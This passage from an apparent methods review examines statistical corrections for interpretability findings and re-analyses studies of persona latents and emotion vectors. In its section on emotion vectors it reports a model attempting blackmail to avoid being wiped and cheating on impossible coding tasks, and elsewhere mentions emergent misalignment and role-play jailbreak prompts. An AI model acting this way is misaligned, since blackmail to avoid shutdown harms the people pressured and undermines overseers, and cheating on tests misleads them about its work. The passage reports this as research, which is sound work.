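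Splitting the data reduces statistical power because each stage uses only half of it. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured this trade-off in a related problem. They had language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as drawing orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then used half the queries for the search and half for testing, with a correction targeting a 10% false discovery rate. This brought the false share down to about the target but also cut the number of true patterns found by 36% on average. Directions in activation space may behave differently, but a 36% loss seems acceptable if the alternative is a list that is mostly false.

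### When almost every latent is significant

All of these corrections assume that some latents have exactly no association with the concept, but with enough text, hardly any latents meet that condition. Favourable film reviews use different words from hostile ones, and perhaps slightly more commas, so even a latent that responds to commas may correlate slightly with sentiment.

Suppose these background correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01 across latents. The z-score of a correlation *r* in *n* texts is about *r*√*n*, plus sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1. The z-scores of the background latents therefore have a standard deviation of

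√(1 + *n* × 0.01²)

which is 1.4 for 10,000 texts and 10 for a million. The Bonferroni limit for 32,768 tests is a z-score of about 4.8 in either direction. With 10,000 texts, about 22 background latents pass it. With a million texts, 63% of them pass, or more than 20,000 latents.

Controlling the false discovery rate can't remove these discoveries, because their correlations are not zero and so they are not, strictly, false. Burns and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the outcome is the network's own output. Changing any input feature changes that output at least slightly, so the hypothesis of no effect is always false. They instead test whether the output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs that plausible replacements for the feature would give.

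One remedy is to set a minimum effect size beforehand and test whether the latent exceeds it. With a million texts, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.001, so a test of whether *r* is above 0.1 would pass almost any latent above 0.105 and none of the background. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), which concerns interactions between a model's input variables, includes a minimum in its definition. It counts an interaction as real only if a model trained on independent data learns it again "at a strength that matters".

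The statistician Bradley Efron proposed another remedy, the empirical null. When someone tests thousands of latents for one concept, most of them are presumably uninteresting, so the middle of the histogram of z-scores shows how uninteresting latents behave. The researcher fits a normal curve to the middle and uses its mean and standard deviation in place of 0 and 1. If the fitted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, a z-score of 5 becomes 5/3, and its p-value rises from 0.0000006 to about 0.1.

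An empirical null also widens when the texts are clustered or the p-values are wrong for some other reason, so it is a useful check on the whole analysis. But if a network spreads its information about sentiment thinly over half its latents, the fitted null will include that information as background, and the test will miss it.

### How knockoffs work

The knockoff method tests each latent more strictly than the tests above, which pass any latent associated with the label, so every latent that correlates with a useful one passes too. Candès and colleagues call a variable null if it adds no information about the label once all the other variables are known. To find the variables that are not null, they compare each variable with a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff.

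1. For every latent *Xⱼ*, create a knockoff *X̃ⱼ* without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the same joint distribution as the originals, to the point that swapping any latent with its own knockoff leaves the distribution of the whole set unchanged. If the latents follow a Gaussian distribution, it is enough that *X̃ⱼ* has the same variance as *Xⱼ* and the same covariance with every other latent. The covariance between *Xⱼ* and *X̃ⱼ* can be lower, and should be, or nobody could tell the two apart.
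2. Train one model to predict the labels from all the latents and all the knockoffs together, and compute *Wⱼ* = |weight of *Xⱼ*| − |weight of *X̃ⱼ*|.
3. For a null latent, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so *Wⱼ* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with *W* below −*t* therefore estimates the number of null latents with *W* above *t*.
4. Find the smallest *t* for which

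(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and select every latent with *W* ≥ *t*.

The method needs no p-values, so it avoids the many null draws needed to compute them, and it works for any relation between latents and labels. But it requires knowing the distribution of the latents. It also can't return a short list, because of the 1 in the numerator. At *q* = 0.1 it selects at least 10 latents or none, and at *q* = 0.05 at least 20 or none.

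### 129 of 512 latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and kept the 512 of its 32,768 latents with the highest average activation. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled by sentiment as positive or negative. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian with the latents' estimated covariance and used L1-penalized logistic regression as the model in step 2. At *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula in step 4, at most 11 latents had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

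Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the threshold limits false positives, and a latent that misses it may be informative but weak, or redundant. If two latents are always active together, neither adds information about sentiment once the other is known, so both are null by Candès's definition, however well they track sentiment.

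The study's own figures suggest that it missed some informative latents. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive *W* and 180 did not. Null latents are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, so there should be at most about 360 of them. That leaves about 150 informative latents, give or take 20, while the list of 129 should contain about 116 after subtracting the expected false positives. This calculation assumes that the knockoffs are valid, which may be a mistake, for a reason given below. The study's results also don't cover the 32,256 latents that it left out for being less active.

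The 10% limit applies to the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the procedure, and a single list can exceed it. Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is therefore too strong. The list also depends partly on the knockoffs, which are random, and Enkhbayar drew them only once, from one seed. To handle this randomness, *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) proposes running several reasonable versions of the analysis and, in each one, dividing one unit of credit equally among the selected variables, which here are latents. After averaging and rescaling, a latent that every version selected gets 1 and a latent that none selected gets 0.

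A negative *W* means that the regression happened to give the fake a larger weight than the original latent. The method relies on this happening for about half of all null latents, because it uses the negative values to count false positives. The lowest value here is −0.445. Enkhbayar calls the latents with negative values misleading and suggests that they encode spurious correlations with sentiment, but a negative sign is not evidence of that.

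The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 5.40 is circular. It divides the average *W* of the selected latents by the average absolute value of *W* among the rest, but the latents were selected using *W*. The same calculation on the top quarter of random numbers from a normal curve gives a ratio of 2. The 77.4% accuracy was measured on the training sentences. An unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 inputs, one for each latent and one for each knockoff, would classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences correctly even if their labels were random, though the L1 penalty should reduce that.

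The Gaussian assumption is probably the most serious problem. A latent is exactly zero on many inputs and never negative. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest *W*, was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. Its Gaussian knockoff is never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two are easy to tell apart even without the labels. Swapping them therefore changes the joint distribution, and the argument that the signs of *W* for null latents behave like fair coin flips no longer applies. The signs could be biased in either direction, so the real false discovery rate might be above or below 10%.

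Enkhbayar's construction could also miss real latents. It sets the covariance between each latent and its knockoff to the latent's variance minus *s*, where *s* is the same for every latent and at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is close to zero when latents are strongly correlated. If *s* is 0.01 and a latent has a variance of 1, its correlation with its knockoff is 0.99, so the two are almost interchangeable in the regression.

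Most of the 129 latents are probably related to sentiment. Testing them on new sentences, with shuffled labels as the null, would take a few minutes.

### Tests that allow stopping early

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop once the results are clear. With ordinary p-values, this raises the false positive rate. Someone who tests a true null hypothesis at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p < 0.05 gets a false positive about 19% of the time.

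Several papers from 2026 control false discoveries with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Madras and colleagues explain it as the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting against the null. If the null is true, the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so having $100 is evidence that the null is false. If each new batch of data gives a new e-value, the researcher can multiply them and stop at any time.

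The version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH, accepts the *k* largest if all of them are at least

*m* / (*kq*)

and chooses the largest such *k*. It holds under any dependence between latents. That makes it attractive for dictionaries, but it demands a lot of evidence. A lone discovery among 32,768 latents at *q* = 0.1 needs an e-value of 327,680. One standard way of converting a p-value *p* into an e-value is 0.5/√*p*, and by that formula the latent would need a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹², when the ordinary method asks for 3 × 10⁻⁶. Collecting e-values directly from each ablation is usually more efficient than converting.

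In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, accumulating an e-value for each latent from pairs of runs with and without it. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, e-BH accepted six latents, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none in the same data. This is limited evidence against knockoffs, because at 0.05 their standard threshold selects either no latents or at least 20. If only six were there to find, it had to select none. The two methods also test different things, since ablation measures a latent's effect on the output and knockoffs measure an association.

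Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same betting idea for effect sizes. The resulting confidence interval stays valid however often a researcher checks it, so they can stop the experiment as soon as the lower end passes a chosen minimum. For a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, 102 runs were enough to establish that restoring them recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average. A simpler interval that also allows repeated checking required 1,875 runs. Asiaee recommends also applying Bonferroni or e-BH when scanning many components, and acknowledges that a valid interval doesn't show that the chosen measure is the right one.

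### Significant latents with small effects

Researchers often use a list of associations, corrected for multiple testing, as the starting point for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined how well these associations predict the effects of intervening. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language. On 7,063 prompts, they tested each latent for association with the log-probability of the right answer and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task. They used another 1,755 prompts to measure intervention effects.

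For each selected latent, the probe coefficient is the slope from regressing the model's output on the activation's score along the latent's direction at the last token. The attribution is the change in output per unit when the activation is pushed slightly in that direction. The median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. In a separate set of latents chosen for their large coefficients, small steering steps had almost exactly the effects predicted from the attributions.

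Guo and colleagues argue that no statistic computed from ordinary activations and outputs could have fixed this. Suppose an activation has two entries that are equal on every text, and the output always equals their common value. The output could be the first entry, the second, their average, or five times the first minus four times the second. All four rules fit every text perfectly. But if someone raises the first entry by 1 and leaves the second alone, the output changes by 1, 0, 0.5 or 5, depending on the rule. The two entries never differ on ordinary text, so it contains no information about what happens when an intervention makes them differ. Neither more text of the same kind nor a stricter correction would help.

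In Guo's data, almost all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions in which the observed activations differed, partly because each group of comparable evaluation prompts had at most eleven members, which can differ in at most ten dimensions. A larger sample would cover more directions. The limit also applies only to someone without access to the model's weights. With access, one backward pass per prompt gives the attribution, which is how Guo and colleagues computed it.

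The 2.8% to 4.6% doesn't mean that the latents are unimportant or that Benjamini–Hochberg failed. Guo and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of no association, so a latent with a real association and no effect is still a true discovery. A probe coefficient can also differ from a latent's effect for two reasons. When a latent is more active in ordinary text, other latents and the activations at other tokens usually change too, and the coefficient includes their effects as well as the latent's own. The output also doesn't change at a constant rate as the activations change, so the slope that a probe fits across prompts can differ a lot from the model's average response to a small change in the activations. Guo and colleagues found that each of these discrepancies was comparable in size to the probe coefficient, and that the median discrepancy from the uneven response was the larger of the two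 in all four models.

Gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in only 17% to 35%. Probes could score below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any latent that is not active there.

A latent's association with a token is some evidence that the latent affects the model's prediction of that token. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes autoencoders on two Pythia models, with separate texts for training them, labelling their latents and testing the labels. A latent earned a label if a particular next token was more than four times as common as usual when the latent was active. None of 16 null latents met this standard. Removing a labelled latent hurt the model's prediction of that token significantly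 more than its other predictions in 45% of 405 cases, compared with 0.5% for other latents that were about as active. Chance alone would produce about ten such results in 405 tests, so most of the 180 or so are real. The labels in the other 55% of cases had also passed every null control, but ablation did not support them. A test with more text might have detected some weaker effects.

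## What correction would change in published feature findings

Readers can check a published finding against these nulls and corrections only if the paper reports how many candidates were searched and how the final ones were chosen. OpenAI's 2025 study of latents linked to misaligned behaviour reports both in fair detail. Anthropic's 2026 study of emotions includes enough data to recalculate one of its main correlations. Catalogues of automatically labelled latents raise a different problem because their creators label the latents but leave the searching to others.

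### OpenAI's persona latents

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, as in Nadaf's study. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents at the middle layer.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" ranked latents by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after training on bad answers, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. The paper then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. It tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and ended with ten latents. The strongest of these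 had ranked tenth by activation increase. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

That makes 1,600 steering tests. The other latents don't count towards the correction for steering, because the first stage didn't use steering results. Suppose the unsteered model gives no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, a steered model needs 14 misaligned answers for the difference to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests. Correcting for all 2.1 million latents would raise the threshold only to 21, or 48%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar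 search in four open-weight models and found misalignment rates of up to 62%. With 44 questions, a rate of 62% would pass either threshold.

These p-values account for the choice of questions but not the choice of latent. The OpenAI study mainly compares the steered model with the unsteered one. A stricter null would come from running 1,000 random latents, matched for how often they are active, through the same two rounds of steering and recording the best score. Doing this 19 times would take about 1.3 million answers and could give a p-value as low as 1/20.

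The published ranks can also be used to test whether a latent's rise in activation is related to its power to steer. If the two were unrelated, the ten reported latents would be scattered evenly among the 1,000 candidates, with an average rank of about 500. Their average rank is 229, and the lowest-placed ranks 573rd. A rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the two measurements agree more than chance would explain. Some of the agreement could arise because many of the ten stay active over long stretches of text, and such latents might both rise more and steer more strongly whatever they represent.

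The reported effect sizes are probably too high, because the same 44 questions were used to rank, choose and score the latents. If all 40 finalists had a true rate of 30% misaligned answers, and each was scored on one answer per question, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points and the ten highest scores would average about 39%. Taking more answers to the same questions would reduce this bias but leave the part due to questions that happen to suit a particular latent, which new questions would remove.

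Wang and colleagues ran several checks on other data. When they ranked latents on examples from the training sets instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100. Two of the ten, labelled "conflict in fiction" and "first person narrative", fell out of the top 1,000. The evidence is better for those four latents than for the full ten. Steering towards the toxic persona also made text containing bad advice easier for the model to predict and most of the good advice harder. This check doesn't depend on a grader's view of what counts as misaligned.

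The same latent distinguished jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules from other jailbreak prompts, with an AUC of 0.93. The measure was the latent's peak activation in each prompt. Longer prompts have more chances of a high peak, so comparing prompts of equal length would be fairer.

The latent's rise in activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but some unrelated latents would do the same by chance. With nine models of each kind, an unrelated latent has a 1 in 48,620 chance of separating them in the right direction, so we would expect about 43 such latents among 2.1 million. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test because they weren't used in the ranking, and the latent separated those too.

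### Anthropic's emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. An emotion's vector is the average activation for its stories minus the average over all emotions. They used the same 100 topics for every emotion, so topic should mostly cancel out. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues, which makes the vectors less likely to reflect a large but irrelevant source of variance.

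The researchers had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They correlated these scores with how active each emotion vector was when the model read about the activity. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". With 171 vectors and 64 activities, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.44 in either direction, so both correlations are well beyond it.

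The paper lists the Elo scores and the values for these two vectors, so anyone can redo the calculation. The 64 activities are split evenly into eight categories. Two of these, "unsafe" and "misaligned", include items such as helping to plan a terrorist attack, and the model mostly ranks the items in these two categories at the bottom.

| Activities included | Blissful | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
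| All 64 | 0.72 | −0.74 |
| The 48 that are not unsafe or misaligned | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| All 64, after subtracting each category's average | 0.35 | −0.44 |

(The 0.72 differs from the published 0.71 because the listed values are rounded.)

About half of the correlation comes from differences between categories. Within categories, the p-values are about 0.007 and 0.0007, and neither is significant after correcting for 171 vectors, which requires a p-value below 0.0003. Subtracting the category averages may be too strict, since an emotion vector should reflect the difference between helping someone and harming them. But the correlation of 0.71 overstates how well the vector predicts which of two harmless tasks the model prefers.

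The two vectors' values across the 64 activities also correlate at −0.88, so they are close to a single measurement. Sofroniew and colleagues found that an emotion's pleasantness, as rated by a language model, predicts how strongly its vector correlates with preference (r = 0.76). This supports a claim about pleasant and unpleasant emotions better than one about bliss or hostility in particular.

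They next steered with 35 of the vectors on half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores by 212 on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation. Steering is a new measurement, so this result isn't circular in the way the brain imaging correlations were. But they chose the 35 to cover the range from negative to positive, and a wider spread produces a higher correlation. If the spread across all 171 were 70% of the spread among the 35, the correlation for the full set would be about 0.75.

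The preference test also used very strong steering, at 0.5 times the typical size of an activation. At 0.3, a model steered towards bliss described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about "making someone's day brighter" and didn't mention fraud. So some of the change in preference may have occurred because the model was no longer processing what the activity was.

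The best-known result came from much weaker steering. In one test, an early version of the model reads emails saying that it will soon be wiped and that the manager responsible is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and 0% when steered away from it. With "calm", the rate was 0% when steered towards it and 66% when steered away. If each figure comes from 50 runs, as in a related experiment, the difference between 22% and 72% has a p-value of around one in a million, which is small enough to remain significant after correcting for tests of all 171 vectors at several strengths. In seven programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, changing the steering strength for "desperate" from most negative to most positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

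It is less clear whether the effect is specific to desperation. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both lowered the blackmail rate, so an unpleasant emotion isn't enough to raise it. A second family of vectors, built from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, had little or no effect and is a useful partial control. But it covers only 15 emotions, so even if "desperate" had a larger effect than all of them, the p-value could not be below 1/16. A few hundred random directions with off-target effects matched to those of the "desperate" vector would give a much better null.

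In the same study, the researchers also rejected one of their own findings. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, whether or not the character showed it. Its accuracy on held-out text was 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of text, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training text, which a null based on guessing was too weak to reveal.

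The published results for real transcripts include no rate that a correction could change. The researchers ranked more than 6,000 transcripts by each vector's activation, looked at the top 50 for each of the 171 vectors, and described a few interesting ones. These work as illustrations, but estimating how often an active vector matches the situation would require knowing how many of the 8,550 vector-transcript pairs matched. Outsiders can run some of the missing calculations on other models. For instance, *Gemotions* repeats the procedure on Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B with 171,000 stories, and shuffling the emotion labels on such a dataset would take little extra work.

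### Catalogues of labelled latents

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes EleutherAI's pipeline for writing and scoring descriptions of latents. A catalogue that labels every latent does not pick out the highest-scoring ones, so it needs no correction for selection at that stage. Its labels should instead be judged by how much evidence supports each one.

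Correcting for the number of latents tested makes little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used this kind of pipeline to label 540 latents and tested each description on 100 examples, half of which activated the latent. Someone guessing would get about 50 right. A score of 69 is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 540 latents, and 77 would be enough for 1.5 million.

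Smaller tests leave more room for luck. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 passages per latent, ten chosen at random and four chosen because they activate it. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge who says that no passage does will be right 71% of the time. A judge who picks four passages at random will get all 14 right once in 1,001 attempts, so the lowest possible p-value, for a perfect score, is about 0.001. Even so, if at least 20 latents in a set of 1,000 had perfect scores, the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% would accept them.

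Guessing is the wrong null because latents from untrained networks get scores similar to those from trained networks. Researchers could also score each latent with a description written for a different latent, which would show how much of the score comes from descriptions vague enough to fit almost anything. Scoring the 540 latents cost $45, so this control would cost about another $45.

Searching a feature catalogue for one concept can return mostly wrong labels, even when such errors are rare in the catalogue as a whole. Suppose that 100 of 1.5 million latents respond to deception and are labelled correctly, and that one in 10,000 of the others is labelled "deception" by mistake. A search for the word then returns about 250 latents, of which about 150 are wrong. Anyone who plans to monitor a model with those latents has to test them on new text first.

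### Four outcomes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates errors of estimation, such as uncorrected multiple comparisons, from cases where researchers measure one thing and claim another. A correction can remove a false positive or reduce an exaggerated effect, but if the measurement is sound and the claim goes beyond it, researchers have to narrow the claim, for example from "the network computes this" to "this can be read out".

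| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with persona latents raises and lowers misalignment | Stands | Works in both directions, with similar results in four other models |
| Steering with "desperate" and "calm" changes blackmail rates | Stands | Survives a correction for all 171 vectors |
| Units in an image network detect concepts more often than random directions do | Stands | Rotation removed 80% of the detectors |
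| Misalignment scores of the ten chosen latents | Shrinks | The same 44 questions selected and scored them |
| Emotion vectors predict preferences with correlations above 0.7 | Shrinks | About half comes from differences between categories |
| Removing a concept direction has 2,552 times the effect of removing a random one | Shrinks | Most of the ratio comes from the number of dimensions |
| BERT learned to represent sentiment | Narrows | Probes on untrained copies were not significantly worse |
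| Latents with high label scores are learned features | Narrows | Random networks score about as well |
| A direction encodes whether an answer is correct | Narrows | It tracks the model's own judgement more closely |
| A steering direction is specific to sycophancy | Narrows | It beat unrelated directions, but not sign-randomised ones at the 0.01 level |
| 129 latents carry information about sentiment, at most 10% of them falsely | Cannot be judged | The Gaussian knockoffs didn't match the latents |
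| Emotion vectors match the situation in real transcripts | Cannot be judged | The examples were selected and no rate is available |

The first outcome applies only to the claim in the table. For example, the finding that persona latents change behaviour stands, but that does not settle whether "toxic persona" is the best name for the strongest latent.

Many other findings can't be judged because nobody outside the project knows how many candidates were tested. A p-value of 0.0001 for one latent becomes 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction if the researchers tried 100 latents, and 0.1 if they tried 1,000. Without that number, the only way to check the finding is to rerun the experiment on new data.

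### Arguments against strict correction

One objection is that exploratory work shouldn't have to pass the tests used to confirm a result. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, harshly criticize the field's reliance on intuition and striking pictures, but they also call intuition essential and want researchers to use it as a starting point for testable hypotheses. In the OpenAI search, ranking 2.1 million latents by activation only had to produce a list worth steering, so a strict threshold at that stage could have discarded useful candidates for no benefit. A list of 100 leads with 20 good ones is valuable if following up each lead takes little work.

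This defence applies to the search but not to the conclusions drawn from it. Once a paper names a latent "deception" or recommends it as a monitor, other people will rely on the name, so the name needs evidence from data the search didn't use.

A large effect seen repeatedly mostly needs no correction for false positives, since no plausible number of comparisons explains a jump from 22% to 72% in one test and similar changes in seven others. But replication doesn't protect against a flaw that every test shares. If researchers run a new search in every model, the best of many candidates will look strong each time. Similarly, a steering direction that really controls the choice of the letter A will do so in every model. Vetter and colleagues give their 62% as the highest rate they reached, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical persona latent does.

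Replication by a different method is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less so. Their result doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder or a ranking of latents.

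The third objection is that strict thresholds discard rare but real features, sometimes before any test takes place. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, leaves out latents with fewer than about 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens. A latent active on two tokens per million would be excluded, however meaningful it was.

A latent that tracks a rare concept can still be statistically significant after correction. Suppose only two of 10,000 texts mention a concept, and a latent is active on exactly those two. The chance of this for an unrelated latent that is active on two texts is about 1 in 50 million, which remains significant after correcting for 32,768 latents. If the latent is instead active on one of the two and on one other text, the chance is about 1 in 2,500, which does not. Correction is therefore most likely to exclude latents that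 are both rare and imperfect. Collecting more texts about the concept helps more than relaxing the threshold, as long as the researcher estimates false alarms separately on ordinary text. When missing a real feature could do serious harm, as with a safety monitor, a higher false discovery rate can be a reasonable choice if people then check every candidate.

### A reporting checklist

A paper claiming that a direction encodes a concept should report:

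1. Whether the claim is about readout, activity, control or use, and for which model, layer and kind of text.
2. The number of candidates at every stage, including layers, token positions and steering strengths that the authors tried and dropped.
3. The rule that selected the reported directions, and the data it used.
4. The effect on data that played no part in the selection, with related items such as questions on one topic kept together.
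5. The null, the number of draws, and whether each draw went through the same search as the real direction.
6. The scores of all candidates, including those that failed, in a file that others can download.
7. For steering, the results in both directions, the off-target disruption, and whether the model still understands the input.
8. For a label, how often it fits a random sample of the texts that activate the latent, and how common the concept is in ordinary text.
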